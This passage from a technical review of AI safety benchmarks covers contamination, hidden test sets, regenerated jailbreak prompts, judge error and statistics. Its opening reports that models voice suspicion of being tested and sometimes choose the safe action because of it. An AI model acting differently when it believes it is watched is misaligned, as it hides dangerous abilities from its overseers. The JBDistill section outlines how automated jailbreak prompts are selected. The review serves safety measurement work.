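The public tests include questions about deception, which have no counterpart among the internal tests and produced by far the most suspicion. Without the two versions of DeceptionBench, the public average falls from 17.6% to 8.6%. Every public test still has a higher rate than every internal one, but with so few internal tests, the rest of the gap could also come from differences in subject or style rather than publicity. Meta suggests that the model may have encountered discussions of the public tests in training, or that the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic to it. Rewriting a public test's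 scenarios to be realistic, while keeping their subjects, would help show which explanation is right. Publishing an internal test would not be enough.

#### Does suspicion change the answers?

Suspicion distorts a score only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared replies with and without signs of suspicion and found a statistically significant difference on three of 20 evaluations. On AbstentionBench, the model correctly declined to answer 86% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 56% when it did not.

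The model expressed suspicion in only about 100 of the 1,180 replies, so the effect on its total score is small. If suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the score from 56.3% to 58.8%. The true effect could be smaller, because questions that look like tests may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. It could be larger, because a model can suspect a test without saying so, and Meta treats its figures as a lower bound.

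None of the nine tests in the table is a collection of harmful requests like HarmBench. A model's suspicion that it is being tested might matter less for such collections, because a well-trained model should refuse a blunt request whether or not it expects a real user. Suspicion could matter more for adapted tests, where the harmful purpose is less clear and a model that looks for one is more likely to find it. The triggering cues in many benchmark requests may also help a model recognise them as tests, though Meta's figures do not measure this.

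Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In its reasoning, the model sometimes named Apollo and gave the test as its reason for choosing the safe action. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Keeping prompts secret or replacing them addresses contamination and tuning, but not evaluation awareness if the prompts still look like tests.

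### Keeping the test set hidden

The most direct way to protect prompts is not to publish them. McGregor and colleagues examined how well 26 benchmarks guard against this and other problems. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a likelihood that starts at 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either number. For example, unlimited runs by developers have a severity of 0.8. MLCommons restricts runs of AILuminate, which the reviewers estimate cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The remaining risk is $0.8\times0.3=0.24$, so AILuminate earns $0.8-0.24=0.56$ points.

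BenchRisk groups the failures under five headings, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark keeps its value over time. Scores were rescaled to a range of 0 to 100, and 20 of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less for longevity. AILuminate scored highest, at 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, came second with 52, while its public version scored 9. McGregor and colleagues did not score HarmBench, JailbreakBench or ALERT, but they gave 5 to the Anthropic conversations from which most of ALERT's prompts come.

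These scores measure precautions, not how long each benchmark stayed useful. BenchRisk compared the longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with humans, but had data for only seven benchmarks, too few for a conclusion. Scoring the precautions also requires judgement. Five reviewers who separately scored one benchmark agreed only moderately, and at least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. Still, the scores are low mainly because most of the benchmarks publish their prompts, as academic researchers are encouraged to do, and this is easy to check.

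AILuminate publishes a practice set and keeps the official test prompts private. It also withholds the judge, so developers cannot use it as a filter. Developers can learn from the practice set what kinds of request to expect, but the official score depends on requests they have not seen. Every model is tested on the same hidden prompts, so scores are comparable as long as the set stays in use.

Hiding the test set or the judge limits outside scrutiny. Independent researchers found AdvBench's near-duplicates and ALERT's vague prompts because they could read the prompts. Outsiders have to trust the operator to look for such faults in a hidden set, and they cannot measure a hidden judge's errors. The operator could reduce this problem by letting a few independent reviewers inspect the material in confidence, or by publishing each test set when it is retired.

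A hidden set can also leak through use. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the prompts there, and someone at the company could find them in the logs. Each additional run increases this risk. Secrecy also doesn't make the requests more realistic. If the same people write the public and private prompts to the same instructions, a model that has learned to recognise their style will do well on both. MLCommons's plan to draw future seeds for its jailbreak benchmark from the hidden set would therefore reduce contamination without necessarily broadening the benchmark.

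### Selecting new attacks with JBDistill

A benchmark can also stay public if its makers replace it often enough. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, a different team from the one that built CART, automate the replacement. Their method, JBDistill, produces a fixed set of prompts in three steps:

1. Take a set of seeds, in this case HarmBench's 200 standard requests.
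2. Run several published attack methods on each seed, using four small open models as practice targets. These are called development models. The rewritten requests form a large pool of candidates.
3. Try the candidates on all the development models, and keep those that succeed on the most.

An evaluator then sends the same selected prompts to every target model. The compute-intensive search happens only once, and no target is searched more thoroughly than another, so the results are easier to compare than those from CART or Rainbow Teaming.

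How to select the prompts is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose the pool has four candidates and there is room for two:

| Candidate | Aim | Development models that gave a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | 4 of 4 |
| B | Fraud | 3 of 4 |
| C | Harassment | 2 of 4 |
| D | Harassment | 1 of 4 |

Choosing the most successful candidates gives A and B, which drops harassment from the benchmark. Choosing the best candidate for each aim gives A and C. A combined method chooses the best candidate for each aim, then fills any remaining places with the most successful of the rest.

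The team tested these methods on ten models that it had not used in the selection. The ten models make 45 pairs, and a pair counts as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' attack success rates do not overlap.

| Prompts | Mean ASR | Pairs separated, of 45 | Seeds represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, unchanged | 18.4% | 34 | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
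| Most successful | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |
| Best for each seed | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 34 | 100% |

Prompts that worked on the four development models also tended to work on the other ten, so the selection worked as intended. But the most successful prompts separated fewer pairs of models than the unchanged HarmBench requests, and a random choice from the pool separated the most. A benchmark distinguishes models poorly when nearly all of them fail it, much as it does when nearly all pass. The differences are only a few pairs and could be due to chance, but an evaluator who wants to rank models has little reason to choose the prompts with the highest success rate. Choosing the best prompt for each seed looks like a better compromise.

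The team can make a new edition by adding recent attack methods or development models, or by repeating the process with different random choices. Scores from different editions are not directly comparable, because a higher failure rate could mean a worse model or a harder set of prompts. Running several models on both editions would give an estimate of the difference in difficulty. The choice of development models can also bias the scores, since prompts that succeed on one company's older model may work unusually well on its successors. Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias and found no evidence that it was significant.

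JBDistill keeps all its prompts open to inspection, but every new edition inherits the aims of the old seeds. This is because each candidate prompt stays linked to its original request, and the judge checks the reply against that request. Unless someone added new seeds, an edition made from HarmBench in 2027 would still test the same 200 aims as in 2024. It could expose a model that had memorised the old wording, but not one that had learned to refuse those aims in any wording while complying with others.

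### Regenerating the categories with AIR-BENCH Live

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) goes further and also renews the list of hazards. The original 2024 AIR-BENCH had 314 narrow risk categories based on government and company policies. In the new version, a program searches 16 sources of law and policy, including the US Congress and China's internet regulator, for clauses about testable harms. Language models compare each clause with the existing categories and either match it to one or propose a new one. People can review the results at several points.

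This process added 21 categories, for a total of 335. They draw on 31 policy clauses from seven jurisdictions, 17 of them from the United States. The new risks include theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks, election manipulation with synthetic media, and violations of children's privacy. HarmBench's seven categories do not specifically cover most of these.

The program also replaced every old prompt. For each category, a language model writes eight requests, each in the style of a randomly chosen kind of person. A stronger model criticises each draft, and the first model revises it. Five of the eight remain after selection. The program then makes a second version of each with an added appeal to authority and translates both versions into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

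#### How much harder are the new prompts?

The team ran 14 models on the old prompts and the new English ones, using the same judge for both. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. The new version is harder in that the average score fell by 0.06. The change varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2's by 0.19, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose by 0.03.

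Two of the 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 on both versions because filters in front of them blocked every prompt. Their scores therefore don't measure how the models themselves would have replied. Without these two, scores fell by 0.07 on average.

The comparison changes the wording, the appeals to authority and the categories all at once. The new categories cannot account for the whole fall. They make up about 6% of the total, so even if every model had fully complied with every request in them, the average would have fallen by only about 0.045. The rest must come from the rewritten prompts in the old categories, but the figures do not separate the effect of the new wording from that of the appeals to authority. A model's fall is therefore weak evidence that it had been contaminated by the old prompts or that its developers had tuned it to them.

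Replacing all the prompts means new scores can't be compared directly with earlier published ones, so it was essential to run the same models on both versions. The method also gives one company's models a good deal of influence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the prompts, criticised them and judged the replies, and two other OpenAI models were among the targets. Human review is optional in an unattended run. Outsiders can inspect the prompts, but each edition starts to become outdated as soon as it is public.

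AIR-BENCH Live inherits fewer of the old aims than JBDistill does. Its new categories come from recent policies, and a new prompt in an old category need not match any particular old request. However, some of the old collection's emphasis will carry over, because the summaries that describe each category to the program draw on the intent of the old prompts, and the old categories keep their original instructions to the judge. The method also depends on legislators and regulators to notice a harm before it becomes a category.

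### Checking new editions with SSP-Bench's stability score

Regeneration raises a question that a fixed benchmark does not: if someone ran the whole process again, would the models come out in the same order? SSP-Bench, the framework that Deniz and colleagues built, includes a score for this. If $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation between two editions, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, then

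$$\mathrm{Stab}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

When there are no ties, stability is the share of model pairs that both editions put in the same order. In the AIR-BENCH example, excluding the two models whose filters blocked everything leaves 12 models, or 66 pairs. Both versions put 51 of these pairs in the same order, so the stability is $51/66$, or about 0.77. Kimi K2 moves from second place to seventh. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, a score of 0.5, so 0.77 is less impressive than it looks. The two AIR-BENCH versions also differ on purpose, whereas SSP-Bench compares editions made by the same process with different random choices.

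Stability alone is not enough, because a benchmark can rank models consistently by tiny differences. Deniz and colleagues therefore combine it with discrimination, the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point:

$$Q=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Stab}\cdot\mathrm{Disc}}{\mathrm{Stab}+\mathrm{Disc}}$$

If stability is 0.9 and discrimination is 0.3, $Q$ is 0.45, below their ordinary average of 0.6. If no pair differs by more than a point, $Q$ is 0 no matter how stable the ranking is.

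A high stability score supports comparing models' ranks between editions, but not their scores. One edition could be 20 points harder than another and still put every model in the same order. A high stability score also doesn't show that the ranking is right. If the judge is too lenient with one style of answer, it will probably make the same mistake in every edition, and this consistency will raise the stability score.

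#### Where SSP-Bench's prompts come from

For its safety tests, SSP-Bench starts from a public database of AI incidents and controversies instead of an older benchmark. A language model writes harmful requests based on documented cases, and automatic checks remove any that are out of scope, unclear or no longer harmful. A panel of small models responds to the remaining requests, and the generator uses the results to decide which subjects need more or harder requests.

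A second panel of models then helps choose the final set. If a share $p$ of these models responds acceptably to a request, the request's separability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half of them do and zero when all or none do. The selection gives most weight to separability, and also favours requests that are difficult, unlike one another and unlike those in the old benchmark.

Of the three regenerated benchmarks, this one relies least on old seeds. It is still limited to the subject of the benchmark it replaces, and an incident database covers only harms that have already happened and attracted attention. Because the selection favours requests on which models disagree, the average score is a poor estimate of how often models ordinarily fail, as with MLCommons's 264 seeds.

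#### A misleading disagreement

Deniz and colleagues compared SSP-Bench's safety ranking with a ranking averaged over nine older tests and found almost no relationship ($\tau$ = −0.016). Seven of the older tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests, but the other two measured whether replies contained offensive or harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, $\tau$ rose to 0.670, meaning that the old and new rankings agreed on about 84% of pairs. Most of the apparent disagreement came from averaging two different abilities. An evaluator should rule out this kind of mismatch before concluding that rankings changed because models had memorised published prompts.

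### Who keeps a benchmark up to date?

All these remedies need ongoing work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. They planned to ask how benchmarks age as the meaning of "safe" changes, and told participants that they were not asking about contamination. The participants still brought up contamination, saturation and the tendency of any measure to lose its value once people aim for it, and saw all three as more immediate problems.

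Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He believed that a prompt stops being valid as soon as anyone shares it, so he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published and planned to replace it regularly. The evidence on contamination doesn't support so strict a view, since public prompts still expose failures in many models, but planning for replacement still makes sense.

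The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They described the work as expensive and poorly rewarded. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that was hard to obtain. He also said he was trying to keep up with online communities that kept finding new ways around safeguards, and hiding the prompts would not solve that problem.

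The participants who worked in industry evaluated their companies' systems with internal tests rather than published benchmarks, and kept revising those tests in response to deliberate attacks, user logs and complaints. These tests can follow real use much more closely than a fixed pool, but companies rarely let outsiders examine them.

Five people, found mostly through the researchers' professional contacts and social media, cannot represent the field, and they may have wanted to present their work in a good light. Their benchmarks mostly concerned mental health, bias, toxicity and well-being rather than harmful requests like those in HarmBench. Li and colleagues recommend that companies tell benchmark developers how they use the benchmarks, and that the two groups agree on when to revise or retire one. Safety benchmarks have no established equivalent of the version numbers and notices that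 warn software library users when a release is out of date.

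## What can a score from a seed pool be compared with?

The safest comparison is with another score from the same seeds, test generator, settings and judge, such as the score of a second model or an earlier version of the same model. Comparisons with published results, other benchmarks or failures in real use require further assumptions, and recent experiments show that these assumptions often don't hold.

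### Five prompt sets crossed with five judges

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much of a safety score comes from the prompts and how much from the judge. It used five benchmarks whose hazard categories all draw on AI companies' usage policies: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, HarmEval, HEx-PHI and ForbiddenQuestions. Each supplied a set of prompts and a judging protocol, meaning the judge model with its instructions, rubric and threshold. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five protocols judged the same replies, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and protocol. Four of the models were ordinary chat models, six were versions that other developers had trained further, and three were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their refusals.

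The ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how much can depend on the judge:

| Judging protocol | Unsafe rate on the same replies |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions judge asks only whether the reply gives some kind of answer, while JailbreakBench's judge looks for specific harmful details.

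Khan and Hadfield-Menell then changed one part at a time. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 when they changed the judge and 0.099 when they changed the prompts. But the judge had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.05, so they call the result suggestive.

The comparison appears to leave out the ForbiddenQuestions judge, which rated almost everything unsafe and did not distinguish between models. Including it would have made the judge's effect much larger. These prompt sets are also more alike than public benchmarks in general, since they follow similar policies and two of them borrow from AdvBench, so adding ALERT's crowdworker messages might have increased the effect of the prompts.

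Changing the prompts or the judge also changed the ranking of the models, mostly in the middle. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe, but one model trained for finance moved across nine positions. An evaluator comparing two mid-ranked models could therefore find either one safer, depending on the benchmark.

#### Agreement by hazard category

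If two benchmarks measure the same thing under the label "fraud", they should rank models similarly on fraud. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared that agreement with how similarly a single benchmark ranks models on different hazards:

| Hazard | Same hazard, different benchmarks | Different hazards, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
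| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The figures are average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings. The first four hazards pass the test because the first number is higher, but the margins are tiny. With 13 models, a single rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.95, so a difference of 0.03 is too small to show which correlation is really higher.

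The fall to about 0.3 for privacy may partly reflect disagreement among judges, which was greatest on borderline replies, such as a general explanation of how data breaches expose people, or a refusal that goes on to discuss the subject. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched categories by their labels, so the benchmarks' privacy categories may cover different things. They treat this analysis as exploratory.

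### Which judge should a merged pool use?

Suppose a pool takes its fraud seeds from JailbreakBench and its privacy seeds from HarmEval. If each set keeps its original judge, a model might have 10% of its fraud replies and 40% of its privacy replies labeled unsafe just because HarmEval's judge applies that label more readily. Using JailbreakBench's judge for both sets makes the two rates easier to compare, but the privacy rate is then no longer comparable with published HarmEval results.

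An evaluator can avoid this problem by saving the replies and judging them twice, once with the original judges and once with a single judge. The first set of scores can be compared with published results if the settings also match, and the second can be compared across categories. Replies to HarmBench's copyright requests should be scored by their original judge both times, because a general safety rubric does not check for copied text.

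A single judge may not reliably apply each benchmark's own definition of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with the one they already used.

Even with one judge, the difference between two models' scores is more informative than either score alone. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) treat the scenarios, rubric, test generator, judge and sampling settings as one measuring instrument, so replacing any of them creates a new instrument. A judge that is equally harsh on two models raises both unsafe rates and leaves the difference roughly unchanged. A different test generator can change the difference itself, as one might expect from CART's experiment with generators and judges. The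 judge can also affect the difference, because the unstable rankings that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found show that judges are not always equally harsh on every model.

### How often are judges wrong?

A judge's verdicts can change a good deal when only its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to assess six models' replies to HarmBench's 400 text requests. DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but several in the middle swapped places.

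Much of this instability probably comes from copyright requests. Their unsafe rate varied by 39.6 points, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. They make up a quarter of the set, so they alone could move the total by about ten points. Zhang judged them with a general harm prompt instead of HarmBench's text-matching judge, so an evaluator who uses HarmBench's judge should see smaller swings. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which prompt was most accurate.

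*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four common judges with human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. HarmBench's judge agreed with people about 93% of the time in its original tests, but 45% of the time on one model's replies to undisguised requests.

These figures can be reconciled because the people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals in an ordinary run. Suppose 850 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, and a judge classifies all of them correctly but only half of the other 150. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, even though it does no better than chance on the replies that determine the ASR.

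#### Correcting a score for judge error

If the judge catches a share $s$ of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, a true unsafe rate $p$ produces a measured rate

$$q=s\,p+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If the measured rate is 20%, $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, the true rate is about 17.6%. If $f$ is 0.10 instead, the true rate is 12.5%. A small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can therefore affect the estimate more than the number of tests does.

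False alarms matter even more when one success is enough to count a seed as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, its errors are independent, and each seed has ten variants, about 9.6% of seeds will appear broken even if every reply is safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds this problem in an attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of a request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest attack success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

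Correcting a score for judge errors requires error rates measured on the same kind of reply. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges on Chinese replies to plain and disguised requests. No judge both caught the most unsafe replies and raised the fewest false alarms on the disguised requests. All seven missed more unsafe replies when the request used an acrostic, which hides a message in the first characters of several lines. Other models produced most of the reference labels and experts checked samples, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

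Adding more votes from the same judge helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, because the model repeated its mistakes. Using a panel of different judges also helps less than one might hope. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed with one another but disagreed with people.

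#### Rubrics for individual prompts

A more promising approach is to give the judge a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubrics that list the harms a reply to each prompt might contain, with exceptions such as conceptual discussion. On 236 replies, their judge agreed with human labels 95.3% of the time with these rubrics and 87.3% with a general safety prompt. The difference is 19 replies, and the test prompts were the team's own, but two other judge models also did better with the rubrics.

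Each seed in a pool could keep its rubric when a test generator rewrites the seed, so the judge would still look for the original harm. Rates for different hazards still can't be compared unless rubrics from different sources are equally strict, which someone would have to check.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery and the balance between refusing harmful and harmless requests. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results. Gringras also estimated a generalisability coefficient, which is near 1 if an average over these benchmarks reliably separates models and near 0 if it does not. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. This interval is so wide that the average could separate models quite reliably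 or hardly at all, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the work as evidence of near-zero generalisability.

Gringras's work also shows that a poor judge can produce misleading findings. Using a keyword search for refusals instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the keyword search showed DeepSeek's refusals of clearly harmful or borderline requests falling by 14.2 points under one way of splitting up tasks, while the model judge showed them rising by 3.6.

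When only a few models are tested, two benchmarks can also appear to agree or conflict by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues compared benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). Across seven models, the rank correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Across 18 models, it was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

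AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, while R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe conduct in a stored record. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, yet it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. It may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because weak models often fail to finish tasks.

Wang and colleagues found closer agreement between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test that used StrongREJECT prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so it is reasonable to check the results of one against the other.

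### How much information do many tests from one seed carry?

A model that refuses one variant of a seed will often refuse the others, so ten variants give less information than ten independent tests. Kaur's correction for near-duplicates applies here too. It divides the number of tests by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per seed and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same seed. This gives the equivalent number of independent tests, $n_{\text{eff}}$. With 100 seeds, ten variants each and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, so the 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

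If 200 of the 1,000 tests succeed, the ASR is 20% whatever the correlation, but its 95% interval changes:

| Correlation within a seed | Equivalent independent tests | 95% interval for the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 16.6% to 23.4% |
| 0.3 | 270 | 15.2% to 24.8% |
| 0.6 | 156 | 13.7% to 26.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the results for each question and calculating the error from those averages, so the evaluator does not have to guess $\rho$. For a pool of 100 seeds, the standard error is the standard deviation of the seeds' success rates divided by $\sqrt{100}$. In the example with $\rho=0.3$, the standard deviation would be about 24 percentage points and the standard error 2.4 points, which gives the same interval as the design effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations,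 notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

More variants cannot make up for too few seeds. As $m$ grows, the information from each seed approaches that of $1/\rho$ independent tests, so with $\rho=0.3$, 100 seeds are equivalent to at most about 333 independent tests. An evaluator who can run 1,000 tests could instead use 500 seeds with two variants each, which are equivalent to about 769. Ten variants per seed still make sense for finding weaknesses, where the aim is to discover a wording that works.

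Results for a single hazard need extra care because the error estimate becomes unreliable when there are few seeds. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for this kind of estimate. JailbreakBench has only ten harmful requests per category, and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has only 24 seeds per hazard.

#### No failures, and searches

When no test succeeds, the data give no estimate of $\rho$. Treating 1,000 passes as independent would put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 0.3%. Counting seeds is safer. If none of 100 randomly drawn seeds produced a success, the upper limit on the share of seeds that would produce one is about 3%. Kaur also warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the standard exact formula for such limits, which assumes a whole number of independent tests.

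In a search such as CART, every test can depend on all the earlier ones, so grouping tests by seed is not enough. Kaur counts the whole search as one trial, and an evaluator has to repeat the search from the start to measure how much its result varies.

#### Comparing two models on the same seeds

Using the same seeds for two models gives a more precise estimate of their difference, because the same seeds are usually hard for both. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method for paired comparisons to more than two models. Suppose each model's ASR has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the difference has a margin of error of about 6.7 points, and a five-point gap looks like noise. If the models' success rates on individual seeds have a correlation of 0.6, the correct margin is about 4.3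 points, and the same gap is statistically significant.

### What does the score say about failures in use?

A score from a seed pool means very little by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack success rate as an estimate for a particular distribution of attack goals. Evaluators choose most pools for coverage, difficulty or convenience, so a model could pass every test in a pool and still fail on a kind of request that is common in practice but absent from the pool.

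To estimate the share of all messages that lead to a harmful reply, an evaluator would need the share $\pi_c$ of messages that make a harmful request in each category $c$, and the model's failure rate $r_c$ on requests like those. Multiplying by a severity $h_c$ gives the expected harm per message:

$$F=\sum_c \pi_c\,r_c,\qquad H=\sum_c \pi_c\,r_c\,h_c.$$

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The review illustrates weighting by frequency with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the 2024 version of AIR-BENCH and the frequency of each category in WildChat:

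| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat messages | Requests not refused, per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column follows the review's formula, although the review prints different figures for the last two rows, apparently by mistake. The model failed about seven times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but the estimated number of failures is about 800 times as high. Weighting failures by severity could reverse the order again, putting self-harm first if one failure there counted as more than about 820 failures on sexual content. Such weights are value judgements, so an evaluator should publish them and show how the result changes with different weights.

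These estimates also assume that WildChat users word their requests as AIR-BENCH does. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful questions with 25 rewrites and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Category weights cannot correct for differences in wording, so the evaluator would need a sample of real requests within each category. No large public collection of real attacks exists.

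Comparisons between models also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. The ratios between models changed when gibberish and replies that neither refused nor caused harm were also counted as failures.

### What must a report state?

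Someone who reads a score needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see what the number counts:

- **Seeds:** the benchmarks and versions, the selection rule, and the number of seeds from each source and category.
- **Tests:** whether the evaluator replayed or adapted the seeds, with the test generator's version and settings, the number of variants per seed, the rule for stopping, and any check that the variants kept the original aim.
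- **Target model:** the exact version, system instructions, sampling settings, reply length and any filters.
- **Judge:** the model and version, its full instructions, rubric and threshold, and its error rates on human-labelled replies from the same kind of test.
- **Counts:** the number of tests and successes in each category, the number of seeds with at least one success, and how many replies the evaluator collected for each test.
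- **Uncertainty:** an interval that allows for several tests per seed, with the correlation or effective sample size.
- **Comparison:** at least one other model, or the unchanged seeds, under the same conditions.
- **Intended claim:** the requests that the score is supposed to represent, and any weights for frequency or severity.

The number of replies per test can affect a score and is easy to overlook. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply matched the majority verdict of 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and three replies raised this to 95%. However, a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even if the model answers it harmfully in 40% of tries.

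Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. The rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful reply, to 1.2%, if all five replies to each were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate, and none that reported the correlation between related tests.
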